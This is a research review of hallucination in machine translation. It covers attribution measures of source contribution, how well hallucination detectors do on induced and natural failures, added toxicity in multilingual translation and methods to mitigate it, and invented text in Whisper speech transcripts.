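When Voita and colleagues increased the training data from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, the source contribution rose and became concentrated on fewer source tokens. Within a single training run, the source contribution first fell, then rose, and then changed direction again while the model slowly settled.

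Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, also saw such stages, but their results on data size were the opposite. In their French and Kazakh experiments, models trained on less data had high source contributions. They had first trained their models on text in each language separately, which may explain the difference. A high source contribution is therefore not a reliable sign of a well-trained model.

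Ferrando and colleagues found that source contributions in a multilingual model were much lower when it translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than when it translated in the opposite direction. They suggest that the model responds to a prefix in a language with little training data much as it does to a perturbed prefix, but they did not test this.

Errors in the training data can determine the content of a hallucination. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, added 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 German–English ones. In one version, 21 English sentences appeared 1,000 times each, always with a different, unrelated German sentence. The model trained on this version hallucinated on 9 of 21 German test sentences that were not in its training data, and 8 of the 9 outputs were exact copies of English sentences from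 the training data. It translated a sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future as one about a football player who had never experienced such a victory.

In another version, 21 German sentences appeared 1,000 times each, paired with a different English sentence every time. The model then produced repetitive text for 16 of them. The first version gives much better evidence of origin than a source share does, because the exact sentence is in the training data and the test source contains nothing like it.

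### Altering the source sentence

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) altered the source instead of the prefix, so the model wrote every word of the output itself. They took 50,000 sentence pairs from the training data of an English–Chinese model and changed the English by randomly deleting characters to misspell words, capitalising the first letters of random words, or inserting a random token at the start of the sentence.

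They then used BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, to select hallucinations automatically. The translation of the original sentence had to score above 0.3 against the human translation, and the translation of the altered sentence had to score below 0.03 against the translation of the original. They excluded outputs that mostly copied the English. This left 623 pairs from misspelling, 270 from title-casing and 1,307 from insertion. Each pair contains a reasonable translation and a hallucination, produced by the same model from nearly identical sources. In one pair, a few misspellings in a passage about Republicans Abroad and recent elections led the model to write that administrators may keep or delete comments.

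Xu and colleagues used LRP on these pairs to test three hypotheses about hallucination:

- **Low source contribution:** the model relies too much on the prefix and too little on the source, as the results of Voita and colleagues suggested.
- **Local source contribution:** the model relies on a small subset of the source tokens. Katherine Lee and colleagues had proposed this in 2018.
- **Static source contribution:** the distribution of contributions over the source tokens hardly changes from one output token to the next, whichever tokens are involved.

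Contrary to the low-contribution hypothesis, the total source contribution was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations. Reliance on the uninformative end-of-sentence marker doesn't explain the increase, because the marker accounted for 10.8% of the source contribution in the hallucinations and 11.2% in the normal translations.

Xu and colleagues think the earlier result may have differed because a forced, unrelated prefix is not the model's own output. This is plausible, but there are other possible reasons. They analysed only the first 15 tokens of each output, so they would have missed a drop in source contribution later in the sentence. Ferrando and colleagues did see a drop in text the model wrote itself, but they had altered the prefix and used ALTI+ instead of LRP. A low source share under ALTI+ has also been a useful sign of naturally occurring hallucinations,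 as discussed below.

When the source sentence contributes little to a translation, the content may still come from elsewhere in the prompt rather than from the model's weights. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, gave decoder-only models five example translations before the sentence to translate. In one case, the model Tower produced a hallucination with respect to the source by copying the translation from the first example instead of translating the new sentence. The source contributed only about a quarter as much to the output as that example did.

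The local-contribution hypothesis fit the results better. Xu and colleagues measured the proportion of source tokens whose average contribution exceeded a threshold. This proportion was about one standard deviation lower in the hallucinations, both repetitive and more fluent. They chose the threshold that gave the largest difference, so the true effect may be smaller. The contributions were concentrated near the beginning of the source, even when the misspelled or title-cased words could be anywhere in the sentence.

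### Staticity

In a normal translation, the important source tokens change as the model moves through the sentence. Staticity measures how little they change. Let $\mathbf{R}_t$ be the list of contributions that the source tokens make to output token *t*. Xu and colleagues divide the output into *M* segments of *k* tokens each and average the lists within each segment, which gives $\bar{\mathbf{R}}^{(1)}, \dots, \bar{\mathbf{R}}^{(M)}$. They then compare neighbouring segments:

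$$s_k = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{m=1}^{M-1} \cos\left(\bar{\mathbf{R}}^{(m)},\, \bar{\mathbf{R}}^{(m+1)}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no contributing token in common. Suppose a source has three tokens, and their average contributions are (0.6, 0.2, 0) in one segment and (0, 0.2, 0.6) in the next. The cosine is 0.1, because the largest contribution has moved from the first token to the third. If the second list is (0.5, 0.3, 0) instead, the cosine is 0.98. The source's total contribution is 0.8 in every segment, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

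A model can therefore depend heavily on the source and still fail to translate it, if it relies largely on the same few source tokens at every step.

The higher staticity of hallucinations was much clearer in LRP contributions than in raw attention weights. In LRP contributions, staticity was higher by 3.16 standard deviations for repetitive outputs and by 2.16 for the others. In attention weights, it was higher by 1.92 for repetitive outputs but lower by 1.10 for the others.

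### Applying the pattern to natural hallucinations

Xu and colleagues next checked whether the pattern also appears with unaltered source sentences. For each language pair, they trained a neural network with fewer than 400 parameters. Its inputs were staticity at several segment lengths and the contributions of the first and last few source tokens. All of its roughly 1,000 training examples came from altered source sentences.

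For the test, the researchers translated EU legislation from German into English and TED talks from English into Chinese. Neither resembled the translation models' training data much. They mostly selected translations that scored poorly on automatic measures. Bilingual annotators found detached hallucinations in 189 of 423 German–English translations and 111 of 408 English–Chinese ones. The table gives the AUC of several detectors as a percentage. LASER compares the meanings of source and translation, and XLM-R is a large language model that they trained on artificial hallucinations.

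| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, all features | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| LRP without staticity | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| LRP without the first and last tokens' contributions | 92.7 | 96.1 |
| Same features from attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| LASER | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| Translation model's own probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |

Removing staticity lowered AUC by 15 to 17 points, whereas removing the individual contributions made little difference. The detector had never been trained on natural hallucinations, so this is good evidence that the static pattern also occurs in them. It missed some, such as outputs in which the model mistranslated a long stretch of rare words. Its false alarms were most common on translations that were incomprehensible but still followed the source.

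These test sets contained far more hallucinations than ordinary use would. For a more realistic test, the researchers translated 10,000 English news sentences into Chinese and examined the 20 translations that each detector rated most suspicious. Nine of the LRP detector's 20 were hallucinations, a precision of 45%. XLM-R also reached 45%, and LASER 35%. Combining detectors improved precision. The researchers set each detector to flag 1% of the translations and kept only those that both LRP and LASER had flagged. Eight of the remaining nine were hallucinations, a precision of 89%. Such a combination could find a few cases for a person to review, but the test didn't measure how many hallucinations it missed.

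### How far induced failures resemble natural ones

Inducing a hallucination is useful because the trigger is known. If a model translates a sentence correctly but hallucinates when someone inserts one word, the inserted word triggered the hallucination. Comparing the same sentence with and without the change also rules out the possibility that hallucinations merely come from harder sentences. The trigger doesn't necessarily supply the hallucinated content, though. For example, the misspellings in the election example contained nothing about comment moderation.

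The sentences that produce hallucinations in these experiments may also be unusual. Raunak and colleagues estimated how strongly a model had memorised each training sentence by comparing models trained with and without it. They then inserted common words at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 randomly chosen others. This caused hallucinations for 51 of the memorised sentences but only one of the others. Xu and colleagues also took their sentences from the training data, so their pairs may over-represent memorised text. Natural hallucinations can have other causes, such as the mismatched training pairs described above.

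A more basic problem with a forced prefix is that the researcher wrote the text whose influence the experiment measures. The experiment can show how a model would continue after an error, but not how often or why the model makes that error.

*HalOmi* (2023) compares natural and induced hallucinations. To induce hallucinations, the researchers multiplied the output of a translation model's cross-attention layers by 0.3, which weakens the connection to the source. Annotators labelled both sets by the same rules. The scores below measure how well two detectors ranked the translations (higher is better).

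| Detector | Natural | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model's own probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Source share (ALTI) | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The ranking of the two detectors reversed between the induced and natural hallucinations, even when the researchers matched the two sets for types of error. One likely reason is that weakening cross-attention directly reduces the source's influence, which favours a detector that measures this influence. Anyone who chose a detector by its score on the induced set would have picked the worse one for natural hallucinations.

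## Detectors tested on naturally occurring hallucinations

Natural hallucinations are a fairer test of a detector than provoked ones, but researchers must first find enough of them. Guerreiro and colleagues collected a set for German–English translation, and others have since tested detectors on their data. A low source share under ALTI+ was an excellent sign of fully detached translations but a weak sign of hallucination in general.

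### Finding 294 hallucinations in 1.3 million translations

Guerreiro and colleagues trained an ordinary encoder-decoder model on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and held out the rest for analysis. They then removed held-out pairs whose two sides matched poorly, which left about 1.3 million. They did not alter the source, the prefix or the weights.

The researchers used ten detection methods to narrow 1.3 million translations down to a number that people could read. For each method, they generally took the 250 translations with the most suspicious scores, plus 250 drawn from the most suspicious 0.4%. This gave 3,415 translations for two professional translators to annotate. On a sample that both annotated, the translators agreed almost perfectly about full detachment and repetition, with kappa scores of 0.89 and 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They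 often disagreed about strong detachment, with a kappa of 0.45, so no detector can match the labels for that category closely.

The translators judged 2,048 translations correct and found less severe errors in 1,073. The other 294 were hallucinations: 118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 repetitive. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used the same data but counted 323 hallucinations and 1,044 less severe errors. Neither group explains the difference. The number of correct translations is the same, so 29 translations must have moved from less severe errors to hallucinations. This is likely because a translation could have several labels, such as repetition and a garbled name, and Dale and colleagues kept the most severe one.

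The hallucinations are also less varied than either count suggests. The 118 fully detached cases contain only 44 different outputs. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, found "The staff were very friendly and helpful" 104 times among the 380 examples they took from the dataset, and thought the data looked synthetic. More likely, the model produced one stock sentence for many different sources. Only 4 of the 44 outputs are exact copies of training sentences, but Guerreiro and colleagues found that the outputs contain long strings of words that are frequent in the training data. This is fairly good evidence that the content came from training. Because the outputs repeat so often, a high score on fully detached hallucinations partly reflects catching one recurring failure.

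### Average log-probability

Eight of the ten methods need no human reference translation, and the best of these eight was also one of the simplest. It averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote:

$$\frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x_{1:S},\, y_{1:t-1})$$

*L* is the number of tokens in the translation. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 score about −0.14, while three with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 score about −1.17 and look more suspicious. The score needs almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities. It performed about as well as COMET, which measures quality by comparing the translation with a human one.

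Several methods designed specifically for hallucinations did much worse. One, which counts repeated phrases, raised no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 repetitive hallucinations. Another flags translations in which the model puts most of its attention on the source's end-of-sentence marker, but almost all the translations it flagged were correct. A third uses a neural network trained to spot words that researchers had replaced. Most of what it flagged was also correct, probably because real hallucinations look nothing like a good translation with a few words swapped.

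The failure of COMET-QE, a version of COMET that estimates quality without a reference, was more surprising. Most of the translations it flagged contained errors, but it missed nearly all those that were fully detached from the source. If the researchers had kept only the translations that both log-probability and COMET-QE flagged, they would have lost almost 80% of the hallucinations. They suggest that such quality models are trained on too few very bad translations.

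COMET-QE was more useful for choosing a replacement. The researchers took 200 translations with low log-probability and had the model translate each source ten more times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They kept the version that COMET-QE rated highest. The proportion of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, so the model was able to translate most of the sentences, and the proportion of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to replace, which fits the idea that they come from text the model has partly memorised.

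### The source share on the same data

Guerreiro and colleagues could not tell whether the model had ignored the source when it hallucinated, because the translators saw only the source and the translation. Dale and colleagues used ALTI+ to measure how much the model relied on the source. For each output token, they added up the contributions of all source tokens, then averaged these sums over the translation. They also tried external models. LaBSE converts sentences in different languages into vectors and compares them, and XNLI estimates whether each of the two sentences follows from the other. The table gives AUC as a percentage and the precision at the threshold that catches 90% of the hallucinations.

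| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| ALTI+ source share | 84.9 | 98.7 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 14.2% | 6.0% |

For fully detached translations, ALTI+ was more than twice as precise as log-probability and about as good as the external models. This was the first evidence that a low source share marks naturally occurring hallucinations. For all hallucinations together, ALTI+ had almost no advantage over log-probability. Its precision of 12.5% is poor even in this test set, where flagging every translation would give 9.5%.

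Dale and colleagues think averaging causes the problem. Suppose the source share is 0.6 for a normal token and 0.2 for an invented one, and correct translations average between 0.5 and 0.7. A translation of 20 invented tokens averages 0.2, well below that range. If only 5 of the 20 are invented, the average is 0.5, which is within the range. The real scores fit this explanation. Some strongly detached translations had source shares like those of fully detached ones, and others had shares like those of ordinary errors.

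LaBSE avoids part of this problem because it compares the meaning of the two sentences. But it can only corroborate other evidence of where the text came from, since it would give the same score if a person had written the translation. ALTI+ measures something about how the model produced the text, so it is more relevant to where the text came from, even where it is the weaker detector.

### More languages and single words

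The ranking of detectors changes with the language. *HalOmi* covers 18 translation directions among nine languages, including Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, which have little training data. According to *OTTAWA* (2024), which tests a detector based on word alignment, the set contains 2,865 examples. All the translations come from the smallest version of NLLB-200, a multilingual model. The researchers selected some at random and others because detectors had rated them suspicious.

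Log-probability ranked whole sentences better than the ALTI+ source share did, as the comparison with induced hallucinations has shown. A detector based on unusual attention patterns had worked well on the German–English data but averaged 0.53 over all directions, hardly better than guessing. XNLI also fell close to chance for the languages with little training data. BLASER 2.0-QE, which builds on sentence vectors for many languages, was an exception among external models. It matched the best methods on the well-resourced directions and beat them on the others.

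Professional translators also marked which words were hallucinated, so the researchers could test detectors on single words, without averaging over the sentence. ALTI+ did better than log-probability, and combining the two was better still. Log-probability tends to wrongly flag the beginnings of sentences, where a model has many reasonable ways to start, while ALTI+ tends to wrongly flag the ends of words, which depend mostly on the part of the word already written. A low source share for one token is therefore not enough to show that the model invented it.

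The researchers also tried comparing each token's log-probability with and without the source:

$$\log p(y_t \mid x_{1:S},\, y_{1:t-1}) - \log p(y_t \mid \varnothing,\, y_{1:t-1})$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for an empty source. If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the source and 0.5 without it, the difference in log-probability is only 0.18, and the model would probably have written the token anyway. If the probability without the source is 0.01, the difference is 4.1. For well-resourced languages, this comparison detected hallucinated words better than the ordinary log-probability did. It also comes much closer than a source share to measuring whether the model would have produced the content without the input.

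### Conflicting results on the source share

The ALTI+ results seem to contradict those of Xu and colleagues, who found that total source contribution was slightly higher when a model hallucinated. The two studies used different methods (ALTI+ and LRP), triggers and language pairs.

The method probably isn't the whole explanation. Voita and colleagues also used LRP, and the source contribution fell sharply when they gave the model an unrelated prefix, so LRP can detect a drop. But the two methods give very different results for some tokens, especially the end-of-sentence marker. Dale and colleagues left out LRP because it takes more computation, so their study doesn't compare the two directly.

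The trigger probably matters more. Xu and colleagues altered source sentences from the training data, and their models then relied heavily on a few source tokens. Many of the fully detached translations in the German–English set, however, are stock phrases, which a model can finish with little help from the source once it has begun them. These may be different failures that annotators would both call hallucination. *HalOmi* gives some support for this, since ALTI+ did clearly better on hallucinations induced by weakening cross-attention than on natural ones.

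The translation direction may matter too. For hallucinations and omissions together, the ALTI+ score in *HalOmi* was highest for Chinese–English, at 0.78, and lowest, at 0.52, for English–Chinese, the direction in which Xu and colleagues compared source contributions. The comparison between directions is only suggestive, because ALTI+ is no better than chance at finding omissions and the mix of omissions and hallucinations differs between directions. Each direction also has fewer than 200 examples.

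Trigger and direction therefore seem better explanations than method, but confirming this would take a study that changes only one of the three at a time. Until then, a very low source share is good evidence that a translation is detached, but we can't take a normal share as evidence that it is sound.

### Precision when hallucinations are rare

Almost one in ten translations in the German–English test set is a hallucination, because the researchers selected suspicious ones. In ordinary use the proportion is far lower, and precision falls with it. If π is the proportion of hallucinations, *r* the recall and *f* the proportion of other translations that a detector wrongly flags, then

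$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If 1 in 1,000 translations is a hallucination, only about 4% of the translations flagged by a detector with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate will be hallucinations. For half of its flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

One hallucination per 1,000 translations is a reasonable assumption for a good system. Guerreiro and colleagues found 294 hallucinations in 1.3 million translations, but they annotated only a small selection, so the true rate is at least 1 in 4,400. They cite earlier estimates of 0.2% to 2%, which came from weaker models or noisier data.

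The 67.4% precision of ALTI+ on fully detached translations would fall in the same way. The test set had 118 such cases among 3,415 translations, so that precision means about 106 hits and 51 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%. If only 1 translation in 1,000 were fully detached, precision would be around 5%. The real figure is probably higher, because the test set contains unusually many translations that look suspicious but are correct. Even so, a single flag from such a detector would be a reason to check the translation, but very weak evidence that the system invented content.

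### Source shares in general-purpose models

Zaranis and colleagues also tested the source share as a detector, using 7-billion-parameter decoder-only models prompted with five example translations. They used a larger language model, Llama 3, to identify fully detached translations, and calculated the AUC for the three combinations of model and language with enough cases.

| Model | Direction | Fully detached cases | AUC of a low source share |
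|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | German–English | 11 | 97.3 |
| Tower | English–Russian | 10 | 88.7 |
| Llama 2 | English–Russian | 23 | 52.3 |

The exact numbers are unreliable with so few cases, but the gap between the two models has a plausible explanation. Tower's hallucinations usually copied an example in the prompt, so the example took the share that the source would normally have had. Llama 2's hallucinations were usually not copies, and the source share did not help detect them.

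The normal level of these shares depends on the prompt's layout. In Llama 2, the first example contributed more than any other in over 95% of the German–English translations, whatever it contained. Some correct translations also began with a low source share that rose later. An auditor would need to compare a suspicious output with normal outputs from the same model and kind of prompt.

### How often current models hallucinate

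Estimates of how often recent models hallucinate range from almost never to about one translation in six, depending mainly on the language and on what counts as a hallucination. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, found that leading general-purpose models hardly hallucinate on the older test sets, including the German–English one and HalOmi. To find failures, they had four commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each produce about 4 million translations from English into 11 widely used languages. Three other models voted on which of the 16 million outputs were hallucinations, and five linguists checked the candidates and confirmed 5,435, or about 1 in 3,000. The true rate could be higher, because the voting models may have missed some.

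The researchers then gave the 5,435 source sentences to 17 models, whose hallucination rates ranged from 33% to 84%. Every sentence was in the set because a model had already failed on it, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. The definition of hallucination also covers more than detachment from the source. About two thirds of the confirmed failures of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were translations into the wrong language. For Qwen3-Max, 69% were invented additions. For example, one Chinese translation of a sentence about someone getting a television box for upstairs added that they bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

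Hallucination rates are much higher for languages with less training data. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports rates well above 10% in some translation directions for an earlier generation of models. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) describes a test of five general-purpose models on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, with 200 sentences in each direction. Annotators found hallucinations in roughly 15% to 17% of the outputs with standard prompts, and in about 13% when the prompt included guidance on the dialect. They also counted output whose meaning was inconsistent with the source, so some of these cases may be ordinary mistranslations.

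Newer models still have this problem. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. The translations were good for widely used languages. For a few others, such as Dinka, some systems scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU. The researchers take such low scores from the general-purpose models as a sign of hallucination.

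### Small, fluent additions

The additions that general-purpose models make are often too small for the older detectors to catch. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation provider, cite an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" whose Dutch translation adds the name North Korea. They found LaBSE inadequate for such cases because two extra words barely change the meaning of the whole sentence.

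They tested two other detectors on 197 English–Italian translations, 22 of which contained small additions. The first, a quality model they had trained on artificial additions, raised no false alarms but found only 18% of the additions. The second aligns the words of the two texts and flags any two or more neighbouring words in the translation that match nothing in the source. It found 17 of the 22 additions (77%) but raised 59 false alarms, so its precision was only 22%. The five additions it missed were single words, such as "breathtaking" added to a description of a sea view. Allowing it to flag single words produced too many false alarms.

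Researchers are still trying to train detectors for single words. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes one for Sinhala–English that learns from artificial errors, such as swapped names and distorted numbers. Because an earlier detector trained on replaced words failed, there is reason to wait for tests of this one on natural output. Detectors that rely on uncertainty could instead struggle with fluent additions. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 hallucination detectors on question answering and found that they flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident false ones. If the same holds in translation, a confidently added detail would be especially easy to miss.

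Some additions are good translation. Vasileva and Sim found that models expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" and translated "Al's was around the corner" into Italian as "Al's shop was around the corner". Human translators do the same to help their readers. The extra words come from what the model learned in training, as an invented detail might, so content that is absent from the source is not necessarily an error. Someone still has to check whether the addition is true and whether the reader needs it.

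## Harmful words that translation and speech systems add

Translation systems sometimes produce toxic language when the source contained none, which researchers call added toxicity. Studies of it are the closest existing test of source contribution on unprompted harmful content. The comparison works because the source fixes what the output should say, unlike an open-ended request to a chatbot.

### Hallucinated and mistranslated insults

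*No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on the multilingual model NLLB-200, distinguishes two causes of added toxicity. The model may hallucinate a toxic word that corresponds to nothing in the source, or it may mistranslate a harmless source word as a toxic one. The researchers used ALTI+ to measure how much the source contributed to one word in each of four English translations.

| Source language | Meaning of the source | Word in the output | Source contribution | Researchers' diagnosis |
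|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | Biological clocks keep running without external cues | "idiots" | 0.35 | Hallucinated |
| Quechua | This is like symptomatic treatment | "ass" | 0.20 | Hallucinated |
| Northern Kurdish | Its second claw was larger | "penis" | 0.68 | Mistranslated |
| German | Do not joke about the Holocaust or the Nazis | "Nazis" | 0.77 | Correct |

The numbers fit the diagnoses, but four chosen examples are weak evidence, and the two low values have another possible explanation. "Idiots" depended mainly on "self-absorbed", which the model had already written, and "ass" on "pain in the". After "a pain in the", a model is likely to write "ass" even if the source contains an equivalent expression. The Quechua sentence contains *nanaykuna*, "pains", so the model may have translated that word and then completed a stock English phrase, which the source contribution to the insult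 alone would not show.

### Added toxicity in 164 languages

In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on far more text. They translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. The sentences come from HolisticBias, a dataset built by inserting nouns such as "parent" and nearly 600 descriptors such as "disabled" into templates to make sentences like "I am a disabled parent."

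The researchers measured toxicity by vocabulary rather than meaning. They flagged any translation that contained at least one item from a list of toxic words and phrases in its language. The English list flagged none of the source sentences, even though some templates express hatred of the group they name.

The proportion of flagged translations ranged from 0% to 5% across languages, and was below 1% in all but 13 of them. The range stops at 5% partly because the researchers excluded languages with higher rates, which they attributed to faulty word lists. Nonsense descriptors such as "blicket" had the highest rate, at 3.0%, followed by terms for sexual orientation at 1.5%. Some of the flagged translations of sexual orientation terms had roughly the right meaning but were much more offensive, such as a Spanish slur for "queer".

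Native speakers checked all 14,190 flagged translations in eight target languages and rejected 815, so about 94% of the flags were correct. The lists were much less reliable for some languages, with 36% of the flags wrong in Western Persian and 59% in Simplified Chinese. The speakers also read up to 300 unflagged translations per language and found missed toxicity in at most 2.9%. However, they counted only other forms of listed words, not insults missing from the lists altogether.

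The same detector did badly on ordinary text, where toxicity is rare. In translations of FLORES-200, a set of sentences from Wikimedia sites, it flagged 37 items in these eight languages, but only five were toxic.

### Source contribution to toxic words

Costa-jussà and colleagues then used ALTI+ to compare toxic words with other words. They looked separately at words aligned to a descriptor, meaning output words whose most influential source word was a descriptor word.

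| Measure | Toxic words | Comparison words |
|---|---|---|
| Mean source contribution, any position | 37.5% | 39.0% (all words) |
| Mean source contribution, aligned to a descriptor | 40.1% | 40.7% (non-toxic) |
| Aligned to a descriptor and above 40% | 45.6% | 54.8% (non-toxic) |

The researchers regard a word with a source contribution below 40% as much more likely to be a hallucination. They conclude that many of the 45.6% of toxic words above this threshold may be mistranslations, and that the rest may be linked to hallucination. Both causes probably occur, but these numbers can't show how common each is, because 45.2% of the non-toxic words would also be suspect by the same threshold. The alignment can't show this either, because some source word always has the largest contribution, even when the model invents the output word.

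The paper also reports that the median source contribution differed significantly between toxic and non-toxic words in 84% of the languages with toxicity. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because a significant result means only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and with enough data even a small difference can be significant. Suppose a language has 1,000 toxic words, of which 45.6% lie above the threshold, compared with 54.8% of a much larger number of non-toxic words. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 9.2-point gap is nearly six standard errors. Yet someone who saw only one word's source contribution could hardly do better than chance at guessing whether the word was toxic.

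The test also didn't specify a direction, so it would count a language in which toxic words had the higher median. When the researchers tested whether toxic words fell below 40% more often, the result was significant in 59% of languages. Even 59% may be too high, because each descriptor appears in about 780 sentences, so the errors are not independent. The Kinyarwanda translations, for example, contain 374 similar toxic mistranslations of "queer".

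The threshold would be a poor detector of toxic words. It would flag 54.4% of the toxic words aligned to descriptors and 45.2% of the non-toxic ones. About 0.30% of all translations contain such a toxic word. If each translation had one word to check, about 0.36% of the flagged translations would be toxic, barely more than the 0.30% expected in a random selection.

### Adding translation instability

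A model that is unsure how to translate a descriptor may choose a different word whenever the noun changes. Costa-jussà and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity. For each descriptor and template, they collected the aligned output words across the dataset's 30 nouns. If $p_i$ is the proportion of cases in which word *i* appears, the impurity is

$$G = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

If the model uses the same word all 30 times, *G* is 0. If it uses ten different words three times each, *G* is 0.9.

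The researchers looked at translations with an impurity above 0.9 and a source contribution below 40%. These made up 11.0% of all translations but 22.3% of the toxic ones, and the proportions were almost the same in 20 held-out languages. Instability therefore helped considerably, since it picked out a group with twice the average rate of toxicity. But that rate was still only 0.60%, so more than 99% of the flagged translations were not toxic in this sense, and the rule missed over three quarters of the toxic ones. The researchers say the signal is meant to explain toxicity, not to detect it.

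### Removing toxic pairs from the training data

Changing the training data gives more direct evidence of where added toxicity comes from. *No Language Left Behind* examined training pairs with potentially toxic words and found that many were misaligned, with toxicity on only one side. A model trained on such pairs can learn to add toxic words to harmless sentences.

Costa-jussà and colleagues trained small models for eight language pairs with and without training examples whose two sides had different amounts of listed toxicity. When they removed all such examples, total detections fell by 89%, from 17,080 to 1,853, while measured translation quality generally changed little. This is good evidence that the training data caused much of the added toxicity. It doesn't show which examples were responsible for a particular insult, and part of the reduction may have occurred because the models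 saw toxic words less often.

### Toxic output from non-toxic input

A system can remove added toxicity without knowing what caused it. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, rely on a simple test: the output contains a listed toxic word and the input doesn't. Their method, MinTox, works as follows:

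1. Translate the input normally and check the output for toxic words.
2. If there are any, check the input too.
3. If the input contains none, ban the toxic words from the output and repeat the beam search.

If the input is toxic, MinTox leaves the translation unchanged, because a faithful translation of an insult should still be insulting. *Seamless* (2023) describes speech and text translation systems with built-in mitigation of added toxicity, which it defines the same way.

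An earlier method, ReSeTOX, changes the model's computation instead of banning words. García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023), in *ReSeTOX*, apply a toxicity classifier while the model is still writing. If the partial translation is toxic, they slightly adjust attention's values and its keys, the vectors by which it selects tokens. The adjustment is a single step towards a lower value of

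$$L = \alpha L_m + (1-\alpha) L_f$$

$L_m$ is high if the likely next tokens would make the sentence toxic. $L_f$ increases as the new token probabilities move away from the original ones, which makes the model less likely to depart from the source. A weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between $L_m$ and $L_f$. Unlike MinTox, ReSeTOX doesn't check whether the input was toxic.

García Gilabert and colleagues reduced added toxicity by an average of 57% across 164 languages in their own tests. The MinTox paper compares both methods on a smaller NLLB model.

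| Method | Toxic items, HolisticBias | Toxic items, FLORES | BLEU, FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.407% | 0.592% | 17.96 |
| ReSeTOX | 0.232% | 0.585% | 16.59 |
| MinTox | 0.030% | 0.033% | 17.29 |

MinTox removed far more of the detected words and reduced translation quality less. Part of its advantage comes from banning words on the same lists that the researchers used to measure success. But when a Catalan speaker checked the flagged speech translations of a different model, confirmed cases still fell from 231 to 21. Most of the remaining cases contained the same word, *porqueria*, which the model could still write by splitting it into different tokens.

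Removing the offensive word doesn't guarantee a correct translation. MinTox corrected a Portuguese translation of "I hate right-wing moms" that had used *mamas*, "breasts", instead of *mães*. But ReSeTOX changed a Catalan insult for "a shaggy veteran" to just "veteran", which is harmless but leaves out "shaggy".

The test that MinTox uses is much more useful than a source share for finding added toxicity, but because it only compares the input and output texts, it can't distinguish a hallucinated insult from a mistranslated one. It also misses added insults when the source already contains a toxic word. The researchers suggest that input attribution could help check whether each toxic word in the output corresponds to one in the input, but they leave this to future work.

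### Invented text in speech transcripts

Speech recognition has a similarly clear standard, because a transcript should contain only what someone said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The researchers transcribed every segment twice in the spring of 2023. They looked for transcripts that differed by several words between the runs and were longer than the speaker's words. They then confirmed by hand that 187 segments, or 1.4%, contained invented text. In one, the speaker talks about a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper adds that "he killed a number of people".

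These segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and 38% of the transcripts contained at least one of three kinds of harm:

- **Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes:** 19%
- **False associations**, such as invented names, relationships or illnesses: 13%
- **False authority**, such as thanking viewers or directing them to a website: 8%

Comparing two runs resembles the instability measure in translation, since text that follows the audio should stay the same while invented text may change. The comparison misses any invention that appears in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher. Whisper's settings may explain why the inventions varied so much. It switches to random sampling when its confidence measures are poor, according to Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*.

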